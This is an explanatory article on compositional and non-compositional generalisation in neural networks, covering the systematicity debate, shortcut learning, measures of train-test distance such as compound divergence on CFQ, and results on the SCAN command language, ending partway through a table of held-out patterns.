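# Compositional and non-compositional out-of-distribution generalisation in neural networks, and why benchmark success can mislead

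## What does it mean for a network to generalise compositionally?

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts by applying what one has learned about the parts and how they fit together. For example, someone who knows how to lift a cup, lift a book and push a cup can push a book without being taught. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether artificial neural networks can do the same. The question has been hard to settle, partly because a network can give the right answer for a new combination without working it out from the parts.

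A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples from a training set, compares its outputs with the correct ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Researchers then measure accuracy on a test set, which contains examples not used in training. They usually create the two sets by splitting one pool of data at random, so each kind of example appears about as often in one as in the other. The two sets then follow the same distribution, and the test data are called in-distribution. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different distribution than the training data, as when a network trained on daytime street scenes is used at night.

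Tests of composition use OOD data made of familiar parts in new combinations. The parts, such as objects, colours, actions or operations, are called primitives, and a combination is a particular set or sequence of them. Researchers put some combinations in the training set (the "seen" ones) and keep others for the test (the "held-out" ones), while making sure that every primitive in the test also occurs in training. In *Why Can't I Open My Drawer?*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this with videos of actions. Training and test use the same verbs and objects, but some verb-object pairs appear only in the test. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) do it with sequences of operations on strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or picking out the vowels. (Transformers are the network design behind today's language models.)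 Pruthi and colleagues point out that this method is hard to apply to large commercial models, because outsiders mostly do not know what the training data contained and so cannot tell whether a combination is new to the model.

### Three examples, two programs

Suppose a network receives a two-word command and must output a motion and a target. It is trained on "lift cup", "lift book" and "push cup", then tested on "push book".

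One program that fits the training set is a lookup table, which stores each pair whole next to its answer. Another treats the action and the object separately:

output(action, object) = (motion(action), target(object))

where motion(lift) = UP, motion(push) = AWAY, target(cup) = CUP and target(book) = BOOK. Here is what the two programs produce:

| Command | Used for | Correct output | Lookup table | Rule |
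|---|---|---|---|---|
| lift cup | training | UP, CUP | UP, CUP | UP, CUP |
| lift book | training | UP, BOOK | UP, BOOK | UP, BOOK |
| push cup | training | AWAY, CUP | AWAY, CUP | AWAY, CUP |
| push book | test | AWAY, BOOK | no entry | AWAY, BOOK |

Both programs get all three training examples right, so training accuracy cannot distinguish them. Nothing in the examples favours the rule, either. With two motions and two targets, there are four possible outputs for "push book", and each is consistent with the training set. Which output a network produces depends on its inductive bias, a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the network's design or training method rather than from the data.

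The problem of telling a rule from a memorised list is older than modern neural networks. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) retells a version by the philosopher Gareth Evans, who imagined a language whose ten names and ten predicates make a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for joining them, while another might have learned each sentence as a separate fact. They would agree on every sentence. Evans thought their behaviour could still distinguish them, though some philosophers doubted it. His test was to teach a speaker a new name in a single sentence, then see whether the speaker understands that name with the other predicates. A speaker who knows the rule should do so at once, but one who has only the list has no basis for it.

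That is, in effect, the "push book" test. A wrong answer counts against the rule, but a right answer is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because the lookup table would also pass if it had one more line, "for any command not listed, output AWAY, BOOK". That table is contrived, and a test with many held-out pairs would expose it. But less obvious programs can pass larger tests, and a good score doesn't show which program produced it.

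### The phrase book

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn turned this contrast into an argument against neural networks as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, asked what it would be like to learn a language by memorising an enormous phrase book. One can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest. A learner could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Real speakers are never like that. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" but draws a blank at "the girl loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity: the ability to understand some sentences comes bound up with the ability to understand certain others. (They exempted vocabulary, which really does resemble a phrase book. Knowing "cat" is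 no help with "deciduous conifer".)

The argument then moves from language to thought. Systematicity is to be expected if sentences consist of words and phrases that can fill the same kind of slot in many sentences, but would be a mystery if each sentence were an unanalysed whole. Thought is systematic too, since nobody can think that John loves the girl without being able to think that the girl loves John. So the mental representations behind those two thoughts must share parts. Connectionist networks, as people then called neural networks, work by associations between simple units and in Fodor and Pylyshyn's view have no representations with parts of this kind. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought. They accepted that a network might implement a symbol-manipulating system, as circuits implement a computer program, but in that case the explanation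 would lie in the symbols and the network would be only the hardware.

Russin and colleagues present this as a dilemma in which networks either fail to behave systematically or succeed by implementing the symbolic machinery they were supposed to replace. They also report two objections that weaken the strongest form of the argument. David Chalmers noted that the argument relies on features common to all networks, including those that implement a symbolic system, so if it worked, it would prove that those networks are unsystematic too. Robert Hadley objected to the demand that systematicity follow necessarily from the architecture, since a programmer can write a symbolic system that isn't systematic.

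A more modest reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge withstands both objections. In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026) argue that Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed only that association alone cannot guarantee systematic behaviour, not that no network could behave systematically. Finding one network that behaves systematically does not answer this version of the challenge without some reason to expect the same behaviour on combinations nobody has tried. Russin and colleagues think that modern networks have plausibly overcome the behavioural half of the dilemma, but Willkomm and colleagues, after testing networks trained on thousands of small invented grammars, consider the challenge open.

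One premise of the 1988 argument is that a structured representation must contain its parts the way a sentence contains words. The philosopher Tim van Gelder (1989), in *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, showed that it need not. He called a scheme concatenative when each whole literally contains its parts, as the formula "P & Q" contains "P". A scheme is functionally compositional when general and reliable procedures can build the whole from its parts and recover the parts from the whole, whether or not the whole literally contains them.

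Van Gelder's example comes from a way of coding logical formulas as numbers. If the negation sign is assigned 3 and the letter P is assigned 5, the formula "not P" becomes 2³ × 3⁵ = 1944. Neither a 3 nor a 5 appears in "1944", but factorising it recovers both, in the right order, from the exponents. Van Gelder pointed to networks of the time that stored sequences in a comparable way, as patterns of activity from which the elements could be recovered though none was visibly there. He concluded that networks have at least the raw materials for systematicity without copying symbolic machinery, but admitted that researchers had barely begun to study the processes that would use them.

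A network may compose even if none of its units stands for "push". Whether it does depends on whether some procedure can recover "push" from the network's internal state and whether the network itself uses it. Most tests don't check for either. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, complain that researchers often present their benchmarks as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose claim concerned representations, when the benchmarks measure only behaviour.

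### Five properties under one name

"Compositional" also covers more than systematicity. The textbook principle holds that the meaning of a whole is a function of the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Taken alone, this excludes almost nothing. Count every sentence as one big part with a meaning of its own, and the lookup table satisfies the principle. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, therefore separated five properties that researchers can test one at a time:

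- Systematicity is the ability to recombine known parts and rules. Someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat".
- Productivity is the ability to go beyond the lengths in the training data, for instance to understand longer sentences than any seen before.
- Substitutivity means that swapping a part for a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged.
- Localism means that the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts, however those came about. In 14 − (2 + 3) one can replace the bracket with 5 and nothing changes.
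- Overgeneralisation is the tendency to apply a rule even to its exceptions, as children do when they say "goed" for "went". Hupkes and colleagues treat it as a sign that the learner has a rule at all.

A network can have some of these and lack others. Systematicity is the one at issue here, and "push book" tests it.

Vegner and colleagues revive a scale of systematicity that Hadley proposed in 1994. Weak systematicity covers familiar words in new combinations, provided each word has already occurred in the same position. Quasi-systematicity extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity covers words in positions they never occupied in training. "Push" has already served as an action and "book" as an object, so a network needs only weak systematicity to handle "push book". The invented command languages that researchers have used to test networks since 2018 include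 harder cases.

Hupkes and colleagues argue that any model that succeeds outside its training sequences must build its outputs from some kind of parts by some rule. It is therefore more useful to ask whether those parts and that rule are the ones underlying the data than to ask whether the model composes at all.

### Routes to a right answer

A network generalises compositionally when it answers a held-out pair correctly because it has learned what each primitive contributes and how those contributions combine. Reaching the correct answer in any other way is non-compositional generalisation, and there are at least four such ways.

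A network may succeed on new combinations because its designer built in a bias that suits the task, rather than because it learned reusable parts. In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025) built two networks, differing only in one engineered bias, for picture puzzles in which a coloured shape shifts or rotates on a grid. The network with the bias reached near-perfect accuracy on new combinations in one of the tasks, but its internal features were not reusable parts, and the same bias hurt performance where it did not fit the task.

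A network can label held-out verb-object pairs correctly by using a cue that happens to correlate with the answer. If every training video of pushing showed the same long table, a network that had learned "long table means push" would label a pushed book correctly as long as the test videos showed that table too. Ahn and colleagues found a cue that helps on seen pairs but misleads on held-out ones. Their video models tended to recognise the object and then guess the verb that most often went with it in training. When the researchers tied each verb strongly to one object in training, verb accuracy on the held-out pairs fell below chance. That low accuracy exposed the models' reliance on the object, but reliance on the table would go unnoticed because it would produce correct answers.

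A model may not need all of its input to succeed at a task. If each scene on a robot's table allows only one sensible action, the robot can choose it without using the instruction. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model that never received instructions in training succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a version that did. The training and test scenes were so alike that the picture nearly determined the action. A high score on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model combines the words of a command.

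Finally, a new combination of operations may compute the same function as one seen in training. For example, sorting the letters of a string and then picking the most frequent one gives the same result as picking it without sorting. A network that learned the shorter version in training can answer the longer one without combining anything. Pruthi and colleagues found that models trained to give only the final answer depended heavily on such equivalences. Their accuracy dropped to nearly zero when no test sequence computed the same function as a training sequence.

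### Why a shortcut survives an ordinary test

Correlated cues and ignorable inputs are examples of shortcuts, patterns that give right answers on the available data but are not the rule researchers want to measure. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gathered many such cases and explained them with a toy experiment. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore solve the training set: classify by shape, by number of white pixels, or by location.

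New pictures from the same source preserve all three regularities, so any of the three rules would pass an ordinary test. The network scored well on such a test, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had classified them by location. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the data favoured shape over location. The network's design also mattered. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same detectors at every position in the image, could not have taken this shortcut.

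An in-distribution test can catch overfitting, where a network gets the training examples right but fails on new ones of the same kind. It cannot catch a shortcut, because a random split puts every regularity of the training set into the test set, including the accidental ones. Collecting more data from the same source does not solve this problem. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

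A test can distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule only if it changes the distribution in a way that makes the shortcut fail. Varying the size of the stars and moons makes pixel counting fail, but classifying by location still works. Holding out combinations makes memorising pairs fail, along with guessing the verb from the object, but a network can still rely on the long table in the background or on a scene that permits only one action. What a score on held-out combinations shows therefore depends on what the test changed and by how much, which researchers have tried to quantify. "Push book" differs from "lift book" only in the action and from "push cup" only in the object, which is about as small a step from the training data as a compositional test can take.

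## How is the distance between training and test data measured?

Researchers use two main measures. Concept distance is the number of attributes that differ between a held-out combination and the nearest training combination. Divergence measures how much the training and test sets as a whole differ in their distributions of primitives and of the combinations built from them. Both require researchers to decide what the parts are, and a different choice can completely change the results.

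### Concept distance

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, introduced concept distance to study diffusion models, a kind of image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture. They describe each picture by attributes such as shape, size and colour, each of which takes one of a few values. The distance between two combinations A = (a₁, …, aₙ) and B = (b₁, …, bₙ) is the number of attributes in which they differ:

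d(A, B) = I(a₁, b₁) + I(a₂, b₂) + … + I(aₙ, bₙ)

Here I(aᵢ, bᵢ) is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. The relevant distance for a test combination is to the nearest training combination. For example, "push book" is at distance 1.

A concept graph is a drawing of these distances. Each combination is a point, and a line joins any two points at distance 1. Three attributes with two values each give eight points, which form the corners of a cube. In the main experiment, the attributes are shape (0 for circle, 1 for triangle), size (0 for large, 1 for small) and colour (0 for red, 1 for blue). The training set covers four corners:

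| Combination | Picture | Used for | Distance to nearest training combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | large red circle | training | 0 |
| 100 | large red triangle | training | 0 |
| 010 | small red circle | training | 0 |
| 001 | large blue circle | training | 0 |
| 110 | small red triangle | test | 1 |
| 101 | large blue triangle | test | 1 |
| 011 | small blue circle | test | 1 |
| 111 | small blue triangle | test | 2 |

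Each of 100, 010 and 001 differs from 000 in exactly one attribute, so the training data include examples of changing the shape, size or colour alone. Okawa and colleagues consider these four corners the minimum from which a network could learn to make all three changes.

### Near combinations come first

The training set contained 5,000 pictures, each paired with its three-digit code. Okawa and colleagues used codes instead of written descriptions so that misreading the text could not explain a failure. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they generated pictures from each code. Three simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that the shape, size and colour were right, and the score for a combination was the product of the three.

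The network learned the training combinations first, then those at distance 1, and 111 last. Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth epoch, but the pictures stayed mostly red, the majority colour in training, until about the tenth. Around epoch 20, the network began to use blue correctly in held-out combinations at distance 1. Small blue triangles appeared suddenly around epoch 40. When the researchers added background colour as a fourth attribute, the network again learned the combinations in order of distance, this time up to 3.

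Okawa and colleagues argue that the jump is sudden because a combination needs all its attributes to be right at once. Suppose the probabilities for shape and size have reached 0.9 but the one for colour is still 0.1. The average of the three is 0.63, which looks like good progress, but the product is only 0.08. When colour also reaches 0.9, the average rises to 0.9, while the product rises ninefold to 0.73. In the experiment, colour held back 111. Okawa and colleagues suggest that the same effect partly explains the abrupt gains that researchers have seen in large networks as they grow.

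A toy model makes the argument precise. Suppose a task needs n separate abilities, and a network has the same chance p of picking up each missing one at every step of training. The probability that it has a particular ability after t steps is 1 − (1 − p)^t, so the probability that it has all n is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.1, a task that needs one ability reaches a 90% chance of success after 22 steps. A task that needs two abilities takes 29 steps, one that needs three takes 32, and one that needs ten takes 44. The chance of success on more complex tasks therefore starts to rise later and rises more steeply, but the number of extra steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of abilities.

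The model assumes that the abilities are independent, that the network never loses one, and that the network can use an ability anywhere once it has acquired it. The last assumption does not fit the experiment very well. The network could colour the nearer held-out shapes blue some twenty epochs before it could colour a small triangle blue, so "make it blue" was apparently not a single ability at that stage. Some of the suddenness also comes from the scoring, because the score is a product and stays near zero until its last factor rises. That is a fair way to score a picture that has to match the whole code, but a jump in the score need not reflect a jump inside the network.

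### What the count leaves out

Okawa and colleagues describe their distance as only a "null model", a baseline that ignores differences one would expect to matter. It gives a change of shape the same weight as a change of colour, although one may be much harder to learn than the other. If colour had more values, a step from red to orange would count the same as a step from red to blue.

Another of their experiments shows that the count can mislead. They trained the network on 000, 100, 001 and 111, which puts every held-out combination at distance 1. By the count alone, this should be easier than the original task, but the network drew small triangles when the codes 010 and 011 called for small circles. The only small object in the training set was a triangle, so the network had no evidence that small objects could have another shape. Adding one of the missing combinations and training further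 did not fix the problem, and in some cases the network forgot what it had learned before.

The number of examples matters too. The network quickly learned to change colour once the training set included about ten large blue circles, but it learned to change shape only after the number of large red triangles passed a critical threshold. The researchers also tried photographs of celebrities, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the attributes. The network again learned combinations broadly in order of distance, except that it learned one held-out combination at distance 1 before the training combinations. The researchers attributed this to the unequal numbers of men and women in the data.

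### Atom and compound divergence

Pictures of coloured shapes all have the same few attributes, so counting differences is easy. Sentences are harder to compare because they vary in length and structure, and a test set may contain thousands of them. For such data, *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) proposed comparing the whole training set with the whole test set. The paper calls primitives "atoms" and their combinations "compounds".

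In their example, the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Every verb, name and question pattern is equally common in the two sets, and only their combinations differ. A good test of composition should do the same on a large scale. Atoms should have nearly the same frequencies in both sets, so that unfamiliar words cannot explain a failure, while the frequencies of compounds should differ as much as possible.

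To measure both, Keysers and colleagues use the Chernoff coefficient, a measure of the overlap between two distributions. If item k makes up a share pₖ of the training set and qₖ of the test set, the coefficient is

C = Σₖ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The coefficient is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they have no item in common. Divergence is 1 − C, so it runs the other way: 0 for identical distributions and 1 for no overlap.

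For atoms they set α to 0.5, which treats the two sets alike and penalises any mismatch in frequency. For compounds they set it to 0.1, because whether a compound occurs in training at all matters more than how often it occurs. With α = 0.5, an item that is a hundred times rarer in training than in the test set contributes 10% of what it would if it were equally frequent in both, since 0.01^0.5 = 0.1. With α = 0.1 it contributes 63%. An item that never occurs in training contributes nothing in either case.

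### CFQ and its hardest splits

To apply the method, researchers must know exactly how each example was put together. Keysers and colleagues therefore generated their own dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It contains 239,357 English questions, each with its answer and a formal query that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a public database of facts. The network must translate each question into its query. One of the simpler questions is "Did Dianna Rhodes's spouse produce Soldier Blue?"

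A program built the questions from 443 rules, which are the atoms. The compounds are the ways these rules feed into one another within an example. Small compounds sit inside larger ones, so to avoid counting nearly the same thing twice, the researchers gave little weight to a compound that almost always occurs inside one particular larger compound.

They then wrote an algorithm that fills the training and test sets one example at a time, choosing each example to keep both divergences close to chosen targets. For the hardest tests, the target was the highest compound divergence they could reach with atom divergence no greater than 0.02. They called the results maximum compound divergence (MCD) splits and made three of them, each with about 96,000 training questions and 12,000 test questions. Here is how they compare with more familiar ways of dividing the data:

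| How the questions are divided | Atom divergence | Compound divergence |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shorter queries for training, longer for test | 0.033 | 0.176 |
| No query pattern in both sets | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| MCD splits | 0.020 | 0.694 to 0.713 |

The third row shows that even keeping every test query pattern out of the training set leaves compound divergence close to zero, because nearly all the smaller compounds inside those patterns still appear in training.

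Keysers and colleagues trained three networks from scratch on these splits: a Transformer, a variant called the Universal Transformer, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a sentence word by word. They tuned the networks' settings on a random split, because tuning on an MCD split would have leaked information about the kind of novelty in the test.

| Network | Accuracy on random split | Average accuracy on MCD splits |
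|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% |

A shortage of data does not seem to explain the drop. On random splits, all three networks stayed above 95% accuracy even with a tenth of the training questions. The most common error the researchers found on one MCD split was an omission. For example, when asked for the spouse of a film producer who "executive produced and edited" three films, the best system left out "executive produced".

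The researchers also built splits with compound divergence rising in steps of 0.1 while atom divergence stayed at or below 0.02, and accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy between splits. The difference in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%, although networks were known to struggle with longer sequences. Splits by length were still harder than expected from their compound divergence, so the measure does not capture everything that makes a test difficult.

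### Where CFQ scores stand now

Scores on the MCD splits rose quickly. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) lists averages of 34.6% for a small pretrained Transformer, 49.5% for a much larger version of it, and 90.9% for a model specialised in learning grammar. The paper's own system, which used a language model that OpenAI had trained on code, reached 95.0% with only 1,000 training questions, about 1% of the usual number.

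Drozdov and colleagues got that score by writing a series of prompts that led the model to break each question into phrases. They then picked examples to match those phrases and had the model translate a series of simpler questions before the full one. The model was therefore following a parts-to-whole strategy that people had designed. On a sample of 500 questions from one split, this method scored 94.4%, while ordinary question-and-query examples gave 80.8%. The researchers take the gap as evidence that the model had not simply memorised the test answers during its earlier training, because a model that had done so should not need the help.

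More recently, in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) trained two modest-sized open language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the full CFQ training sets. Trained to imitate the correct queries, the models averaged 81.1% and 78.7%. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded a whole query for being right or partly right raised the averages to 83.9% and 80.8%. The imitation-trained models' wrong answers contained more fragments that were common in the training queries, which suggests that these models fell back on familiar output when a question was new.

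The splits have not changed since 2019, yet the best of these averages is five times what the first networks achieved. Compound divergence can predict which of two splits will be harder for a given network, but not how well networks in general can do. For pretrained models, it is also unclear what the number measures, because it compares the test set only with the CFQ training set, and these models had already learned from vast amounts of other text and code whose compounds nobody has counted.

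### When accuracy rises with divergence

Keysers and colleagues found the same negative correlation in SCAN, an older dataset in which a network translates simple commands into sequences of movements. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found the opposite, also using SCAN. They kept the test set fixed and made 120 versions of the training set by adding varying numbers of invented verbs and phrase structures. Accuracy rose with both atom and compound divergence, and its correlation with compound divergence was between 0.89 and 0.96 for the three kinds of generalisation they tested.

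The formula shows how this can happen. Doubling a training set by adding commands whose primitives never occur in the test halves the relative frequency of everything the two sets share. This multiplies the compound overlap by 0.5^0.1, or about 0.93, and the atom overlap by 0.5^0.5, or about 0.71. Both divergences rise, although no test command has become less familiar. The network also trains on a greater variety of verbs that behave in the same way, which may help it treat the held-out verb like the rest.

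Moisio and colleagues conclude that compound divergence is too vague to serve as a general measure of how compositional a test is. But their results do not overturn the original finding, which concerned splits with almost no atom divergence. In their own experiments, atom divergence rose along with compound divergence, and in the doubling example it would rise by as much as 0.29, far beyond the 0.02 limit. Still, a high compound divergence can result from either more new combinations in the test or more training material that is absent from the test.

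### Measuring the cube both ways

The coloured shapes are simple enough that both divergences can be calculated by hand. The training set is 000, 100, 010 and 001, the four held-out combinations form a single test set, and every combination has equal weight.

The atoms are the six attribute values. Each set has four combinations of three values, which gives 12 occurrences. In training, each of the three 0-values accounts for 3/12 of the occurrences and each of the three 1-values for 1/12. In the test set, these shares are reversed. Each value therefore contributes √(3/12 × 1/12), or about 0.144, and the six contributions add up to 0.866. Atom divergence is 1 − 0.866, or about 0.13. That is well above 0.02, so this is not a clean test of composition by the standard of Keysers and colleagues.

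Suppose first that the compounds are pairs of values, such as "small and blue". Each combination contains three pairs, so each set again has 12. For shape and size, training contains 00 twice and 10 and 01 once each, while the test contains 11 twice and 10 and 01 once each, so the two sets share 10 and 01. Shape with colour and size with colour also have two shared pairs each. That makes six shared pairs, each making up 1/12 of the pairs in both sets, so the overlap is 6/12 and compound divergence is 0.5. If the compounds are triples instead, the two sets share none, and compound divergence is 1.

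The contrast is even sharper if the training set is 000, 011, 101 and 110 and the test set is the other four corners. Every value and every pair occurs equally often in the two sets, so atom divergence and compound divergence by pairs are both 0, and the split looks no harder than a random one. Compound divergence by triples is still 1, so by that measure the split looks as hard as possible.

The diffusion model learned corner 111 later than the three corners at distance 1. Corner 111 is farther from the original training set by both measures, since its compound divergence, measured by pairs, is 1 and theirs is 0.35. But its atom divergence is also higher, at 0.5 compared with 0.09, because it consists entirely of values that are rare in training. The experiment on the cube therefore does not separate the effects of greater distance and rarer values on the delay.

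Keysers and colleagues count compounds of many sizes, so they don't have to choose between pairs and triples, but their results still depend on the rules they wrote. Questions written by people don't come with such rules. Shaw, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation*, therefore counted atoms and compounds only in the formal queries. In a query about geography, for example, "longest" and "river" are atoms and "longest(river)" is a compound. Shaw, Chang and colleagues kept the formula for compound divergence, but instead of limiting atom divergence, they required only that every atom occur at least once in training. A compound divergence of 0.7 on one of their splits would therefore not mean the same as 0.7 on CFQ.

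### How much may a test example share with training?

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) defines a compositional similarity index, c, that lets researchers choose and report the size of the familiar parts. The index is the smallest number of attribute values that any test example shares with its closest training example. It equals the number of attributes minus the largest concept distance in the test set. The original cube has three attributes and its farthest test combination is at distance 2, so c = 1. If a researcher held out only 111 and trained on the other seven corners, c would be 2.

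The difference matters because a network may store several attributes as one unit. Suppose it represents "small triangle" as one unit. With c = 2, it can still handle a small blue triangle because it was trained on small red triangles and only has to change the colour. With c = 1, it was never trained on a small triangle of any colour, so it has to treat size and shape separately. Earlier studies used the same name for both kinds of test, which made their results hard to compare.

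Testing at c = 1 used to require many training runs, because the usual method held out combinations of two attributes at a time and trained a separate network for each pair. Camposampiero and colleagues instead remove all the relevant combinations from one training set, so each network needs only one training run, however many attributes there are. On the cube, their procedure for c = 1 removes every corner with two or more 1s, which leaves the same four training corners that Okawa and colleagues used.

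They trained more than 5,000 vision models on six image datasets with every attribute labelled. The models ranged from simple networks to modern convolutional networks and vision Transformers. An answer counted as correct only if every attribute was right. To isolate the effect of c, they kept the size of the training sets and the number of combinations in them the same at every level.

In most cases accuracy rose with c. At c = 0, where test images contained attribute values that never occurred in training, no model generalised properly. When every test combination had occurred in training, almost all models were perfect. On two of the datasets, most models scored close to 100% when c was 2 or more but did poorly when it was 1. A study that tested only c values of 2 or more on those datasets could have concluded that the networks had learned to combine attributes freely. Models pretrained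 on a large collection of photographs generally did worse than models trained from scratch.

The networks that did best had a separate subnetwork for each attribute, but this made them up to seven times as large. Camposampiero and colleagues found that much of the benefit remained when only the first layer and the final classifier were separate and the attributes shared everything in between. They call this design an Attribute Invariant Network. It added at most 16% to the size of a standard network and raised accuracy on held-out combinations by an average of 23 percentage points. On one set of abstract puzzle images, accuracy rose from 11.3% to 66.2%. However, the designers specified which attributes to separate, and the training images had a label for each one. The gains therefore show that a suitable inductive bias improves generalisation, but not whether an ordinary network would learn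 the same division by itself.

The index, like concept distance, requires a known list of attributes, and photographs of everyday scenes do not come with one. All of these measures compare descriptions of the examples, so they do not show whether a new sequence of operations computes a new function, or whether each operation appeared during training in the position it has in the test.

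## What did tests with invented command languages show?

The "push book" test has a single held-out pair. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a dataset with thousands of held-out combinations, in which a network must translate simple commands from an invented language into sequences of actions. Networks scored almost 100% on one split of the commands into training and test sets and almost 0% on another. Researchers disagreed for the next few years about how to interpret both scores.

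The commands use 13 words and the outputs use six actions: walking, running, looking, jumping and turning left or right. Here are some examples:

| Command | Correct output |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump thrice | JUMP JUMP JUMP |
| turn left after jump twice | JUMP JUMP LTURN |

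Anyone who knows what the 13 words do can work out all 20,910 commands. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, pack it into a list of numbers and then write out the actions one by one. They tried 180 versions and counted an answer as correct only if the whole sequence matched. These were the best average scores:

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy |
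|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | the other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | up to 22 actions | 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" only by itself | "turn left" inside longer commands | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "jump" only by itself | "jump" inside longer commands | 1.2% |

### Why the random split was easy

SCAN's grammar allows only 102 different phrases, such as "walk around right thrice", and a command is either one phrase or two phrases joined by "and" or "after". There are therefore 102 × 102 × 2 = 20,808 two-phrase commands. If a random 80% of all commands go into the training set, each phrase appears there in about 325 different pairs. A lookup table with 102 entries, plus a rule for each of the two joining words, would therefore score 100% on the test without any rule for what "jump", "around" or "thrice" contributes to a phrase.

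Lake and Baroni's network still reached about 93% accuracy when it trained on 4% of the commands, and about 54% with 2%. Even the 2% sample contained every phrase that the test required, eight times on average. A near-perfect score on the random split therefore shows that a network can join two familiar phrases, but is no evidence that it can build a phrase from its words.

### Longer commands and a lonely verb

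The length split tests networks on commands such as "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice", which takes 25 actions. The training set included every word in that command, but no action sequence that long. Lake and Baroni's best all-round network succeeded almost exclusively on the shortest test sequences. Networks failed partly because they stopped too early. When the researchers forced the best network on this split to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

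For the "jump" split, the network was trained on "jump" only by itself, in about a tenth of its training trials, and on "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of command. It then failed on nearly every longer command containing "jump", even "jump twice". It did far better when "turn left" was the command trained only by itself, apparently because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to "walk left" and many other commands, which gave the network plenty of training in using it in sequences. JUMP had never appeared next to another action in training.

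Even the success with "turn left" looked odd. In the run Lake and Baroni examined, the network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

They also compared the network's internal representations of different commands, using a measure on which 1 means two representations point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. "Run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". The closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network did not represent "jump" as similar to the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not help it with "jump twice".

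The network had little reason to treat "jump" as a verb, because nothing in the training data showed that it was one, as Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Jump to better conclusions*. A word that occurs in only one context could have almost any grammatical role. "Hello", for example, also stands by itself, but nobody says "hello around left".

Lake and Baroni had anticipated this objection and tried adding some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Adding eight raised accuracy on the rest to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. They concluded that missing evidence was not the whole explanation, because a learner with a rule should not need so many examples. But Bastings and colleagues held back some training data to decide when to stop training, and two of their networks reached 88% and 89% with eight added commands. Lake and Baroni's networks therefore probably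 needed so many examples partly because of the training procedure.

### Rearranging familiar words

Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, conceded that the "jump" split may test how quickly a network learns a new word more than whether it composes. They made new splits from words that the network already knew well. In each one they held out a pattern involving "right", while the matching pattern with "left" stayed in the training set:

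| Held-out pattern | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "jump around right" | 98.43% |
| any verb with "opposite right" | 47.62% |
| any verb with "right" directly after it | 23.49% |
| any verb with "around right" | 2.46% |

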